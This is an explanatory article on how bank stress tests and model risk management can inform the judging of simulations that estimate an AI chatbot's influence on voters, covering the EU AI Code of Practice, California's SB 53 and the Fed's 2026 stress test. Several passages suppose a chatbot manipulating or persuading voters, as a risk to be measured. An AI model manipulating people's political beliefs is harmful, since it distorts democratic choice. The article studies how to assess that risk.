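# Bank stress tests and model risk management as precedents for judging simulations of AI's influence on society

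## What are simulations of AI influence, and why compare them with bank models?

A simulation of AI influence is a computer model that estimates how an AI system would change what people believe or do once many of them use it. It is a kind of social simulation, in which researchers model many interacting people to see what happens to the group. Developers can run one before releasing a product to estimate effects, such as a chatbot's effect on an electorate, that they could otherwise learn only by releasing it.

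Suppose a developer does this and reports that a year of access to its new model would move support for any political party by less than half a percentage point. Someone then has to decide how far to rely on that figure, perhaps the developer's executives choosing a release date or an official with the power to object. Neither can check the figure against events that haven't happened yet, and the people who built the simulation work for the company that wants to sell the model.

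Bank supervisors have been in a similar position for years. They decide how much loss a bank must be able to absorb, partly by using hypothetical recessions and models that the banks themselves wrote. Those practices now have a record of successes and failures, which is why they are useful to study when asking what can be proved with a simulated electorate.

### Simulated voters

The older technique is the agent-based model. A programmer creates artificial individuals, or agents, gives each one a rule of behaviour, and has the computer apply the rules repeatedly. The group's behaviour emerges from this repetition and is not itself programmed.

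In a simple example, ten voters form a ring, and each talks only to the two people on either side. All ten plan to vote No on a ballot measure until a chatbot persuades one of them to vote Yes. Nobody ever switches back, and a voter switches to Yes a week after at least one neighbour has. There are three Yes voters after one week, then five, seven and nine, and all ten are voting Yes by the fifth week. If a voter instead needs *both* neighbours to have switched, the number of Yes voters stays at one, even though the chatbot is exactly as persuasive as before.

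The outcome also depends on where the converts sit. Under the stricter rule, five converts win over nobody if they sit side by side, but win over everyone else within a week if they sit in alternate seats.

Serious models can have millions of agents, irregular networks and probabilistic rules, but they have the same problem. A laboratory experiment can measure how often the chatbot persuades the person it talks to. The effect after that depends on how people influence each other, so a developer who reports "less than half a point" has made assumptions about that influence, even if the report doesn't state them.

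A newer approach replaces the hand-written rule with a language model. The modeller gives it a description of a person (say, a 58-year-old retired nurse in a small town who votes irregularly), adds a conversation between that person and the chatbot, and asks how the person would now vote. Thousands of these descriptions, matched to census figures, make up a simulated population. The modeller can also combine the two techniques by linking the simulated people in a network and letting them talk to one another.

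Simulating people with a language model is attractive because recruiting thousands of real people is slow and expensive, and it would be wrong to expose them to a deliberately manipulative chatbot. But nobody can read the rule of behaviour inside a language model the way they can read "switch when both neighbours have switched". A developer might even use its own model to play the voters, so that the same system produces both the persuasion and the response to it. Experiments are needed to show how closely the simulated answers match those of real people.

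### From a number to a decision

We need a risk threshold to judge whether half a percentage point is too much. A risk threshold is a level of estimated risk or capability at which a developer or regulator has said it will act, for example by delaying a release. If the developer had set its threshold at one percentage point, the simulated result would pass by a wide margin. However, a simulation cannot establish whether one point was a sensible threshold.

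The decision-maker would probably see the result as part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A safety case for the chatbot might include the claims that the model rarely manipulates people unprompted, that its safeguards stop most users who try to make it do so, and that any manipulation that still occurs spreads too weakly to matter. The simulation is evidence only about the last claim, so a reader still has to check the safeguards separately.

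In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, a survey from the AI risk group SaferAI, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) distinguish risk models from safety cases, which are easy to confuse with them. In their usage, a risk model traces the causal steps from a hazard to a harm and estimates how likely and how severe each path is, while a safety case argues for a conclusion. They want risk models to inform safety cases and do not think a safety case can replace a risk model.

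They also complain that published risk estimates mostly measure what an AI model can do. They argue that capability is a source of risk and belongs among the inputs to an estimate. For example, a finding that a chatbot changes the minds of one in ten laboratory volunteers is a capability score, and it does not show what would happen to a country. A social simulation is an attempt to estimate the effect on a society from capability findings like this one.

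### What the EU and California require

Developers also have a legal reason to produce such estimates. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", broadly the large-scale harms that come with those models' capabilities. Providers can show compliance by following a voluntary code, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published on 10 July 2025. According to *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025), the Commission and the AI Board have confirmed that the code is adequate for this purpose. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, while xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security.

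That chapter, available online as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, names four risks that every signatory must examine. One is harmful manipulation, the risk that a model helps someone bring about "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", whether among the public or among the few people who make important decisions. The wording fits a propaganda campaign better than a slow drift of opinion that nobody intended. But signatories must also look for systemic risks beyond these four, and the examples they must consider include risks to democratic processes.

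Signatories could use a simulation of influence at several points in the process. Under Measure 3.2 they evaluate the AI model itself, and simulations are listed as an example method. Under Measure 3.3 they model the risk by specifying the pathways through which it might come about, and under Measure 3.4 they estimate its probability and severity. They then compare the risk with their own acceptance criteria, allowing a safety margin. Before the model goes on the market, they must give the EU's AI Office what is effectively a safety case: a detailed justification for calling the risk acceptable, and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail.

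There is very little detail on method. Measure 3.3 commits signatories to using "at least state-of-the-art risk modelling methods", building on scenarios they have developed, and using the information they have gathered. The glossary defines "state of the art" as the forefront of relevant research, governance and technology, without specifying any technique.

The rules for model evaluations under Measure 3.2 are stricter. Results must be reproducible and have internal and external validity. But the glossary describes external validity in terms of how well a result represents the AI model's behaviour outside the test, whereas a simulation of influence must also represent people's behaviour accurately. A developer that classifies its simulation as risk modelling under Measure 3.3 could also argue that the evaluation rules do not apply.

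For harmful manipulation, signatories must define measurable risk tiers in terms of the model's capabilities, and may also include risk estimates. A reassuring simulation result therefore cannot replace a capability tier, though it can be part of the argument about what should happen when a model reaches one.

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to enforce these duties by demanding documents, obtaining access to models and requiring corrective measures. Fines run up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists harmful manipulation among the risks that providers of the most advanced models must address. The Office sent its first formal requests for information on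 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their obligations, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

California's law is a weaker example. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and send summaries of certain risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to the bill digest at CalMatters. They must also be more open about how they define and assess their risk thresholds (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). But the statute limits "catastrophic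 risk" to single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage to property, so a shift in public opinion would not ordinarily count. SB 53 matters here mainly because a second legislature has called for risk assessment and left the method to the developer.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) makes this criticism of both regimes. Drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, it found no consensus on the state of the art in AI risk modelling. Even its list of open questions leaves out manipulation, covering only cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and parts of the loss-of-control problem.

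AI developers choose their own methods for evaluating biological risk. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* describes the resulting evaluations as hard to compare across providers, because methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. Simulations of AI's influence are unlikely to be easier to compare, since evaluators of biological risk at least agree roughly on what the bad outcome looks like.

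### The likeness with banks, and its limit

A bank's capital is the funding that comes from its shareholders, which it does not have to pay back. A bank with $100 of loans might have $92 from depositors and $8 from shareholders. If $5 of the loans go bad, the shareholders bear the loss and the bank can still repay its depositors, but it cannot repay them in full if $10 go bad. Shareholders often prefer the bank to have little capital, since the same profit spread over less of their money is a higher return. A supervisor is a public authority, such as the US Federal Reserve, that examines banks and can require them to have more capital.

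A stress test estimates how a bank's finances would fare in a specified hypothetical downturn. Model risk management is the set of rules, roles and checks an organisation uses to govern its reliance on models, since any model may be wrong or misused.

In banking, as with the chatbot, the decision has to come before the event, because a recession is too late to find out whether a bank has enough capital. The firm being examined also holds the data and benefits from a mild result. Kathryn Judge, in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, notes that a bank that does badly in a stress test usually has to build up capital by forgoing dividends or share buybacks. An AI developer whose simulation shows large effects faces a delayed or restricted release. These incentives can bias the result without anyone lying, because a model builder makes dozens of defensible choices,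 like the one between "one neighbour" and "both neighbours", and can lean the same way on most of them.

Judge, a law professor at Columbia, wrote her study for a Microsoft series on what AI testing can learn from other fields. She attributes much of the success of the first US bank stress tests, in 2009, to the public money available to any bank that failed them. In their SaferAI survey, Touzet and colleagues examine finance alongside nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity and submarine operations. They outline a system in which developers model the risk, independent experts audit the work, and regulators compare the results with thresholds set beforehand. Judge writes about AI testing in general, and the SaferAI survey covers AI risk models of every kind. Simulated populations are a special case, and probably one of the harder ones.

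Bank losses are measured in money, and lenders and supervisors can compare a model's estimates with decades of defaults, including those from several recessions. Harm from shifted opinion has no agreed unit. A half-point shift in the vote would matter little in a landslide but could reverse a referendum that would otherwise have split 50.2 to 49.8. The EU Code's example of a fully quantitative estimate expresses severity in euros of damage, which suits a cyberattack much better than an election.

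Harm from AI influence is also hard to count afterwards, because a voter who changed her mind after a month with a chatbot might have changed it anyway. A defaulted loan, by contrast, shows up in the accounts. The Code requires a signatory's safety margin to take account of uncertainties such as the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". A bank that has forecast its loan losses for twenty years can estimate that accuracy from its past forecasts, but a developer simulating an electorate for the first time has almost no record to use.

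## How does a bank stress test work?

The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the central bank of the United States, runs a stress test on the country's large banks every year. Its staff design a hypothetical recession, collect data from each bank, and use models to estimate what the bank would lose and earn over nine quarters of that recession. The lowest projected level of the bank's capital helps determine how much capital the bank must have in ordinary times.

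Banks with at least $100 billion in assets take part, though the smaller and simpler ones generally do so only every other year. That is why there were 32 banks in the 2026 test and 22 the year before (Federal Reserve, 2026). The 2026 test started from each bank's position at the end of 2025. The Fed proposed the scenario in October 2025, settled it on 4 February 2026 and published the results on 24 June. In a normal year, new capital requirements follow in the autumn, and those announced after the 2025 test took effect on 1 October (Federal Reserve, 2025).

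### The capital ratio

Supervisors judge a bank's capital relative to the risks it has taken, because $10 billion would be plenty for a small lender and far too little for JPMorgan Chase. They divide the bank's common equity tier 1 (CET1) capital by its risk-weighted assets. CET1 is the most dependable kind of capital and consists mainly of ordinary shares and profits the bank has kept. Risk-weighted assets are the sum of the bank's assets, each multiplied by a weight for its riskiness.

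Suppose mortgages have a weight of 50% and company loans a weight of 100%. A bank with $100 of each has $150 of risk-weighted assets. If it has $15 of CET1, its capital ratio is 10%. The minimum for every large US bank is 4.5%, and the stress test helps determine how far above that minimum each bank has to stay.

### The 2026 recession

A scenario is a specified path of outside conditions, such as unemployment or house prices. The Fed calls its main one the "severely adverse" scenario. The 2026 version was a severe global recession with extra stress in property and corporate debt. The Federal Reserve (2026) set its main figures beside those for 2025:

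| | 2025 test | 2026 test |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | up 5.9 points to 10% | up 5.5 points to 10% |
| Economic output, peak to trough | down 7.8% | down 4.6% |
| House prices | down 33% | down 30% |
| Commercial property prices | down 30% | down 39% |
| Share prices | down 50% | down 58% |
| Interest rate on 10-year government bonds | down 3.3 points to 1.0% | down 1.8 points to 2.3% |
| Extra interest on medium-grade company bonds | up 3.9 points to 5.0% | up 4.7 points to 5.7% |

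Unemployment peaks at 10% in both the 2025 and 2026 scenarios, but a lender to office developers would probably find the 2026 recession harder, while a mortgage lender might find it slightly easier. The Fed follows published rules when it designs the scenarios, though the rules leave it some discretion.

### From unemployment to losses

The scenario is a list of economic figures and contains nothing about any particular bank. To get from 10% unemployment to a loss at Citigroup, the Fed combines the scenario with data that Citigroup reports about its own business, and runs both through models that Fed staff have developed or selected. For most kinds of loan, the calculation has this form:

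> expected credit loss = probability of default × loss given default × exposure at default

The probability of default is the share of borrowers who stop paying. Loss given default is the share of their debt that the bank never recovers, and exposure at default is the amount they owe when they default. If a bank has $100 million of card debt, borrowers who owe 20% of it default, and the bank recovers 25% of what they owe, it loses $100 million × 20% × 75% = $15 million.

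A recession can affect all three factors. More people lose their jobs and default on their credit cards. A 30% fall in house prices reduces what a bank gets for a repossessed home, which raises the loss given default. Exposure can grow too, because borrowers in trouble often use up their remaining credit before they stop paying, and the Fed counts that extra borrowing.

Trading positions need a different method, since shares and bonds can lose value without anyone defaulting. For ten banks with large trading, processing or custody businesses, the Fed adds a sudden shock to market prices, the default of each bank's largest trading partner, or both. In 2026 it applied these to the positions the banks held on 17 October 2025. The Federal Reserve's *Results for Banks under the Severely Adverse Scenario* notes that the losses could have been different for positions held on another date.

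Banks also keep earning money in a recession. The Fed projects each bank's income from interest and fees, then subtracts its running costs, including the cost of fraud, lawsuits and computer failures. The result is pre-provision net revenue. Provisions are money a bank sets aside for bad loans, often before the borrower has defaulted.

For each quarter, the Fed adds the revenue to the bank's capital, subtracts provisions and other losses, and divides the result by risk-weighted assets. It assumes that the bank's assets stay roughly the same, so a bank cannot raise its projected ratio by ceasing to lend. This fits the test's purpose of finding out whether banks could keep lending to households and businesses through a severe recession. The Fed uses the lowest of the nine quarterly ratios to calculate the bank's capital requirement.

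### A worked example

Imagine a bank with $1,000 billion of risk-weighted assets and $120 billion of CET1, which gives it a ratio of 12%. To keep the arithmetic short, ignore tax and suppose that the ratio is lowest in the ninth quarter, so that the totals for the whole recession give the low point. The Fed's models produce these loan losses:

| Loans | Exposure | Probability of default | Loss given default | Loss |
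|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit cards | $200bn | 20% | 75% | $30bn |
| Mortgages | $300bn | 5% | 40% | $6bn |
| Companies | $350bn | 8% | 50% | $14bn |

The bank loses $50 billion on loans and $12 billion on trading, for a total of $62 billion. It earns $30 billion after running costs, so its capital falls by $32 billion, from $120 billion to $88 billion. Its capital ratio falls from 12% to 8.8%.

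Since 8.8% is well above the 4.5% minimum, the bank gets through the recession. The Fed then turns the size of the fall into a requirement called the stress capital buffer, which the bank must hold on top of the minimum:

> stress capital buffer = the larger of (a) 2.5% and (b) the fall in the CET1 ratio from its start to its lowest point, plus four quarters of planned dividends ÷ risk-weighted assets

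The bank's capital ratio fell by 3.2 percentage points. If the bank plans to pay $5 billion in dividends, that adds 0.5 points, which makes the buffer 3.7%. The minimum is 4.5%, so the bank needs a ratio of 8.2% in total.

If the bank starts the recession with exactly 8.2%, losses take away 3.2 points and dividends another 0.5, which leaves the minimum of 4.5%. The formula is designed so that a bank that meets its requirement should be able to get through the hypothetical recession, pay its shareholders for a year, and still have the capital the law demands.

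The most important international banks must hold more capital than this. The Federal Reserve's *Large Bank Capital Requirements* (2026) lists a buffer of 2.5% for JPMorgan Chase, the lowest possible, and a surcharge of 4.5% for its importance to the world's financial system, which bring its total requirement to 11.5%. Banks that fall short of their requirements face limits on payouts to shareholders and on executives' bonuses, according to American Banker's *Fed sets this year's capital requirements for large banks*. This gives both owners and managers a reason to care about the result.

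### What happens if one default rate doubles

Suppose that a different team at the Fed had built the model for company loans and estimated that 16% of the borrowers would default, instead of 8%. The loss on those loans doubles to $28 billion. The bank's capital falls to $74 billion, and its capital ratio falls 4.6 points to a low of 7.4%. With dividends included, the buffer rises from 3.7% to 5.1% and the total requirement from 8.2% to 9.6%.

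The bank has the same loans as before and faces the same recession, but it needs $14 billion more capital. It would pass under either model, so the pass-or-fail result would not show the difference between the models. The difference matters to the bank's shareholders because the capital above its requirement, which it could in principle pay out to them, has shrunk from $38 billion to $24 billion.

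A difference this large is quite possible. The higher default rate raises the invented bank's losses on company loans from 4% to 8%. In the real 2026 test, the Fed projected that banks would lose 9.0% of their company loans. It also projected losses of 17.1% on credit cards, compared with 15% at the invented bank, and 1.5% on ordinary mortgages, compared with 2%.

The loss rates behind these averages differ widely between banks. For company loans, projected rates ranged from 3.4% at Deutsche Bank's US arm to 48.5% at Morgan Stanley. The Fed attributes such differences to the characteristics of the loans. Part of the gap may also come from how the Fed calculates the rate. It counts credit that borrowers draw just before defaulting as part of the loss, but divides the loss by the average balance.

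Errors can also multiply. If the Fed's model underestimates both the probability of default and the loss given default by a quarter, its estimate of the loss is 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56%, of the correct figure. Someone who checked each mistake separately might find both tolerable. The ring of voters in the previous section was similarly sensitive to a small change in one rule.

The Fed itself has revised one of these factors for certain loans that some banks value at market prices. In September 2025, it agreed to recalculate Morgan Stanley's buffer after the bank asked it to reconsider, and it adopted changes consistent with that decision for the 2026 test. It lowered the assumed loss given default on these loans to a constant 50% and assumed that companies would draw less of their unused credit. The Fed based the 50% figure on lenders' past recoveries, which both it and the bank could use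 as evidence.

### The 2026 results

The 32 banks together would lose $708 billion in the 2026 recession. Ordinary loans account for $625 billion of this, including $203 billion on credit cards, $158 billion on loans to companies and $77 billion on commercial property. Trading losses and defaults by trading partners account for only $37 billion.

The banks' combined CET1 ratio falls from 12.8% to 11.2% in the fourth quarter of the recession and recovers to 12.7% by the ninth. The 1.6-point fall equals roughly $200 billion of capital, much less than the $708 billion of losses, because the banks would also earn $719 billion over the nine quarters. They would make a pre-tax profit of $1.2 billion over the whole period.

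The Fed uses the lowest point because a bank could fail in the fourth quarter, before its capital recovers. If the Fed compared only the start with the ninth and final quarter, the recession would seem to have lowered the banks' capital ratios by just a tenth of a percentage point.

All 32 banks stayed above the 4.5% minimum. Their paths were very different, as these examples show:

| Bank | Start | Lowest | End | Current buffer |
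|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Citizens | 11.2% | 6.7% | 6.7% | 2.5% |
| Deutsche Bank's US arm (DB USA) | 22.6% | 14.4% | 14.7% | 11.5% |
| Goldman Sachs | 14.3% | 11.4% | 16.5% | 3.4% |
| JPMorgan Chase | 14.6% | 12.6% | 15.0% | 2.5% |
| Synchrony | 12.6% | 12.5% | 18.4% | 2.5% |

Synchrony, a credit card lender, had the highest loan loss rate of the 32 banks, at 20.7%. Yet its capital ratio hardly fell, because the Fed projected that it would earn $25.5 billion and need only $16.7 billion for bad loans. First Citizens had the lowest ratio even though its loss rate was 8.6%, because the Fed projected that it would earn $6.5 billion and need $14.5 billion for bad loans. Trusting the results for these two banks therefore requires trusting the Fed's revenue models as much as its loss models.

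Revenue also explains why the combined fall was smaller than the 1.8 points in the 2025 test. According to the Federal Reserve's *Accessibility Tables*, higher loan losses and smaller gains on securities each added 0.2 points to the 2026 fall, while higher interest income reduced it by 0.5 points and other factors reduced it by 0.1. The comparison is rough because ten more banks took part in 2026.

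Some of that extra interest income came from the scenario, in which interest rates fell less than in 2025. The rest came from the banks having just had a good year, because the Fed's models project more interest income in a recession for banks that have recently earned more of it. That assumption may be reasonable, but much of the improvement in 2026 depends on whether it is correct.

### A consequence without a probability

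The Fed does not need to estimate how likely the recession is. It has emphasised that its scenarios are not forecasts, as FindKnowDo's *FRB Finalizes 2026 Bank Stress Tests* notes. The 20% default rate on the invented bank's credit cards is a probability that assumes unemployment reaches 10% and everything else in the scenario happens. The lowest ratio of 8.8% also assumes that the recession happens. Working out the chance that the bank will fail next year would also require knowing the chance of each possible recession.

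The Fed's formula for a bank's capital requirement doesn't include the probability of the stress scenario, so supervisors don't have to defend an estimate of it. They would have trouble doing so, because economists disagree about the odds of a severe recession, and a bank that wanted a lower requirement could always find one who thought the odds were tiny. The bank can still argue that the scenario is too severe or that the models are wrong, but those disputes are narrower.

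A good result is reassuring only about recessions similar to the one in the scenario. Interest rates fall in the 2026 scenario, and lower rates raise the value of bonds that banks already own. A bank whose bonds would lose much of their value if rates rose could therefore do well in this test and still be in danger.

The Fed also fixes the consequence in advance. The formula sets the buffer from the bank's lowest ratio and planned dividends, so officials do not have to negotiate with a bank that has just done badly. They make most of their judgements earlier, when they write the scenario and build the models. The separation isn't perfect, since a bank can ask for reconsideration, as Morgan Stanley did. But this arrangement is stricter than anything an AI developer faces when it simulates an electorate. The EU's code has no formula that converts an estimated half-point shift in votes into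 a restriction on the product.

### The freeze on buffers

In 2026 the Fed temporarily stopped using stress test results to set banks' capital requirements. It had published its models for comment in *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (Federal Reserve, 2025), amid a long dispute over how much banks should know about them. The Federal Reserve (2026) announced that its Board had voted on 4 February 2026 to keep the existing buffers until 2027, when it could calculate new ones with models that took the comments into account. It still ran the 2026 test, mostly with the previous year's models.

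Michael Barr, a member of the Board, voted against the freeze. In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, Barr (2026) argued that the freeze left buffers at "outdated levels" and that the Fed should use the 2026 results, which reflected the banks' most recent risks. He had earlier opposed putting the models out for comment because he expected the tests to stagnate.

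First Citizens is the clearest example in support of Barr. Its buffer is 2.5% because it has never received one based on a stress test. Its ratio fell by 4.5 points in the 2026 test, so the usual formula would have given it a buffer of at least 4.5%, even before counting dividends, and a total requirement of at least 9% instead of 7%. The bank started with a ratio of 11.2%, so it had enough capital anyway, but it could pay out much more of that capital than the test result would have allowed.

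First Citizens, however, was the only bank whose capital ratio fell by more than its frozen buffer. For many of the others, the old requirement may well be stricter. DB USA's ratio, for example, fell by 8.2 points, but its buffer is still 11.5%. Citizens Financial Group, a different bank from First Citizens, has a buffer of 4.5%, although its ratio fell by only 2 points. Dividends would close some of these gaps. The freeze has therefore made requirements less accurate, but not obviously weaker overall.

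The Fed completed its reforms on 30 September 2026. The Board voted 6 to 1 to invite comments on scenarios and models every year and to average results over two years (Campbell, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*, 2026). The rule on openness took effect on 2 November. The Federal Reserve (2026) also announced that it was finalising the models for the 2027 test while proposing further changes to them.

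The Fed will begin averaging in 2028, according to 鲍's article *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The Fed is waiting so that both years in the average come from models the public has commented on. New buffers in 2027 should therefore depend on the 2027 test alone.

Suppose the invented bank's ratio falls by 3.2 points in one test and 4.6 in the next, with the same dividends both times. Without averaging, its buffer would rise from 3.7% to 5.1%, but with averaging it rises only to 4.4%, because the Fed uses the average fall of 3.9 points. If a third test a year later also shows a fall of 4.6 points, the buffer then reaches 5.1%. The Fed expects averaging and its other changes to roughly halve the yearly movement in requirements without materially changing their overall level. Averaging gives a bank more time to adjust, but if the bank's risks have really grown,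 it spends a year with less capital than the latest test would require.

Barr cast the only vote against the reforms and warned that they would significantly weaken both the test and the banks' resilience. Christopher Appel, a former Fed official now at the campaign group Better Markets, made a more basic objection. 鲍 reports that he thinks the Fed should stop relying on the test to set capital requirements and instead use it flexibly to find weaknesses, challenge banks' assumptions and push for corrections. Supervisors would then have to decide what a bank must do after each bad result, and the bank would have a strong incentive to dispute their decision.

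## How are the scenarios chosen?

Supervisors generally want a scenario to be "severe but plausible", meaning harsh enough to expose a weak bank and realistic enough that the bank cannot dismiss the result. A 60% fall in house prices would expose more weak banks than a 30% fall, but few people would accept the result as a reason to demand more capital.

The phrase leaves so much room for choice that whoever writes the scenario can make a test easy or hard. The Federal Reserve has limited its own freedom with written rules, which it publishes in its *Policy Statement on the Scenario Design Framework for Stress Testing*.

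### The Fed's rules

The rules start from US recessions since the Second World War. The Fed also considered running an economic model and picking an outcome with, say, a 1% or 5% chance of happening. It decided against this partly because it doesn't guarantee a recession of any particular depth, and partly because the estimated chances depend on the model. A model fitted to twenty calm years, for example, might give even a mild downturn a 1% chance.

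Unemployment comes first, because the Fed considers it the most representative single indicator of bad economic conditions. The usual rule is:

> peak unemployment = the higher of (a) 10% and (b) the starting rate plus 3 to 5 percentage points

The peak comes six to eight quarters into the scenario. These are the results for different starting rates:

| Starting rate | Peak | Rise |
|---|---|---|
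| 3.5% | 10% | 6.5 points |
| 4.5% (the 2026 test) | 10% | 5.5 points |
| 7% | 10–12% | 3–5 points |
| 9% | 12–14% | 3–5 points |

The Federal Reserve deliberately makes the scenario's rise in unemployment largest when the real economy is doing well. If the test became harsher during a recession, banks would need more capital just as they were losing it, and many would respond by lending less, which would deepen the recession. Economists call such a rule procyclical. The Federal Reserve's *Amendments to Policy Statement on the Scenario Design Framework for Stress Testing* (2019) allowed unemployment in the scenario to rise by less than 4 percentage points under certain economic conditions and added a guide to limit procyclicality.

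The Fed sets the fall in house prices using the ratio of prices to disposable income per person. In the scenario this ratio falls by 25% or by enough to return it to its low of early 2012, after the financial crisis, whichever is larger. The fall is therefore larger when houses have become very expensive relative to incomes. Suppose the 2012 ratio was 100. If the ratio is now 140, returning to 100 means a fall of 29%. If it is now 120, returning to 100 would take a fall of only 17%, so the 25% minimum applies.

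The rule for share prices is similar. They fall by 50%, plus half of any rise over the previous twelve months or minus half of any decline, with the adjustment limited to 10 percentage points. After a 16% rise, the fall is 58%, as in the 2026 scenario. That is deeper than the 46% falls in the recessions of 1973 and 2001 and the 48% fall in the financial crisis of 2007–2009.

A fixed rule makes the test harsher during a boom without anyone having to announce that house prices look too high. Officials could instead judge the danger each year, but they are probably as prone to optimism in a boom as anyone else.

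Before October 2025, the Fed had numerical guides only for unemployment and house prices. It then proposed, and has since adopted, guides for most of the other main variables, including share prices, commercial property, corporate bonds and long-term interest rates. It also asked for comments on the 2026 scenario itself (Federal Reserve, 2025).

The Fed keeps some discretion because many of the guides are ranges. Commercial property prices, for example, can fall by 30% to 45%. For 2026, the Fed set most of the flexible figures in or near the most severe third of their ranges. Using a similar severity for several figures makes the scenarios more predictable, but the Fed acknowledges that it also gives less emphasis to whichever risk stands out in a given year.

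### The added market shock

The sudden market shock that the Fed adds for banks with large trading businesses consists of more than 20,000 separate changes in prices and rates. It doesn't have to be consistent with the recession in the main scenario. In the main 2026 scenario, investors become fearful, inflation falls and interest rates drop, while the market shock is an inflation scare with some features of the 1970s oil crisis, and interest rates rise sharply. The Fed can combine the two because it assumes that the market shock has no effect on a bank's revenue, its ordinary loans or anything else in the test. As a result, a bank with little trading is never tested against the jump in interest rates, however many long-term bonds it owns.

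Under the new rules, the Fed expects to use two market shocks. It will calculate each bank's trading losses under both and count the larger loss, as 鲍 also reports.

### What commenters said about the 2026 scenario

The Federal Reserve received five comments on the proposed scenario and answered them in its *Review of Comments and Summary of Changes* (2026). The main complaint was that too many things went wrong at once. One commenter argued that markets had never suffered such shocks together, and that the scenario's share prices fell faster and further than in any real crisis.

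The Fed replied that no two recessions have been the same and that a scenario may go beyond anything in the historical record. It kept the fall in share prices, partly because shares were already expensive, but accepted the criticism about oil. The proposed market shock had oil prices rising by 77% while investors demanded much more interest on risky company bonds. In the financial crisis, oil had risen by just over 20% during a similar move in bonds, so the Fed cut the oil shock to 27.9%.

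The Fed justified softening one shock by pointing to history, but kept another on the grounds that history is a limited guide. Both decisions may have been right, but a bank reading the rules could not have predicted them. The rules have narrowed the argument about which scenarios are plausible but have not settled it.

A similar exchange concerned commercial property prices. A commenter asked why they should fall by 40% in the 2026 scenario when they had fallen by only 30% in the 2025 one from a similar starting level. The Fed answered that falls of around 40% had been normal from 2021 to 2024, and that 2025 was the outlier. Both falls are within the guide's 30–45% range, so the guide would not have prevented the jump.

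The more technical comments seem to have been the most useful. One commenter tried to reproduce the fall in economic output using the Fed's published model, and got about 4.1% instead of the Fed's 4.8%. The Fed explained that its published description had left out how it determined some inputs, and added the missing details. Another commenter noticed a plus sign in an equation that should have been a minus. The Fed had used the correct equation and the mistake was only in the published document, but outsiders could not have known that until someone asked.

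According to the Federal Reserve's *2026 Final Supervisory Stress Test Scenarios* (2026), the Board generally kept the story and severity of the scenarios it had proposed and updated the figures for new data. It changed the market shock by reducing the shocks to certain commodities and mortgage securities.

One commenter opposed the whole process because the banks taking the test could influence how hard it was. The commenter also expected scenarios to become more repetitive and more tied to past events. Barr (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, had the same worry and warned of "illusory comfort". The first round of comments does not support the fear that banks would quickly succeed in making the scenarios less severe. It is too early to know whether the scenarios will become repetitive, because that would take several years.

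### One scenario or several

The Fed sets capital requirements using one recession scenario, and its policy is generally not to issue additional scenarios. It recognises that one scenario cannot cover every danger, so it makes the recession severe enough that banks that can withstand it could also survive other events that cause similar net losses.

This works for a bank that would lose about as much in those other events as it does in the recession. It works badly for a bank whose main weakness lies elsewhere. Imagine two banks, with these falls in their capital ratios:

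| | Recession | Sharp rise in interest rates |
|---|---|---|
| Bank A, mostly credit cards | 4 points | 1 point |
| Bank B, mostly long-term bonds | 1 point | 5 points |

If the Fed tests only the recession, and we ignore dividends, Bank A gets a buffer of 4% and Bank B gets the minimum of 2.5%. Suppose the Fed makes the recession harsher, so that both banks lose 50% more. Bank A's buffer rises to 6%. Bank B's capital ratio now falls by 1.5 points, which is still below the minimum buffer, so its requirement doesn't change. Only the safer bank has to hold more capital. Adding a second scenario would fix this, because Bank B would then need a buffer of 5%.

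Interest rates can't rise and fall in the same scenario, so a supervisor who worries about both needs at least two scenarios. The Fed has accepted this reasoning for trading losses, where it plans to use two shocks and count the worse one.

There are still good reasons to be cautious about adding scenarios. Each new scenario means more work for supervisors and banks. If the worst result always counts, a new scenario can raise a bank's requirement but never lower it, so adding scenarios becomes a hidden way of tightening the rules. A supervisor could reduce this effect by averaging each bank's two worst results, or by making each scenario less severe as it adds more. These calibration problems seem easier to solve than the problem of Bank B.

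A developer would have the same problem if it simulated its chatbot's influence during only one kind of election. It could make the test harsher by making the simulated chatbot more persuasive, but it would not learn what happens in a referendum, or in a country where most people get their news from a single source.

### Starting from the damage

The Fed can look up how far unemployment rose in past recessions, but there is no comparable record for a war over Taiwan or a long closure of the Strait of Hormuz. Such an event could also hurt two banks in completely different ways. In these cases supervisors sometimes use a reverse stress test, which starts from a given level of damage and works back to the events that could cause it.

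The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, ran a reverse stress test on geopolitical risk in 2026. It published the results on 31 July, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ECB publishes results of 2026 geopolitical risk reverse stress test* (2026). The ECB told 110 banks to assume that their CET1 ratios had fallen by at least 3 percentage points, and asked each bank to identify the geopolitical events most likely to cause that fall in its own ratio. A bank with a ratio of 15% thus had to explain how it might fall to 12% or lower.

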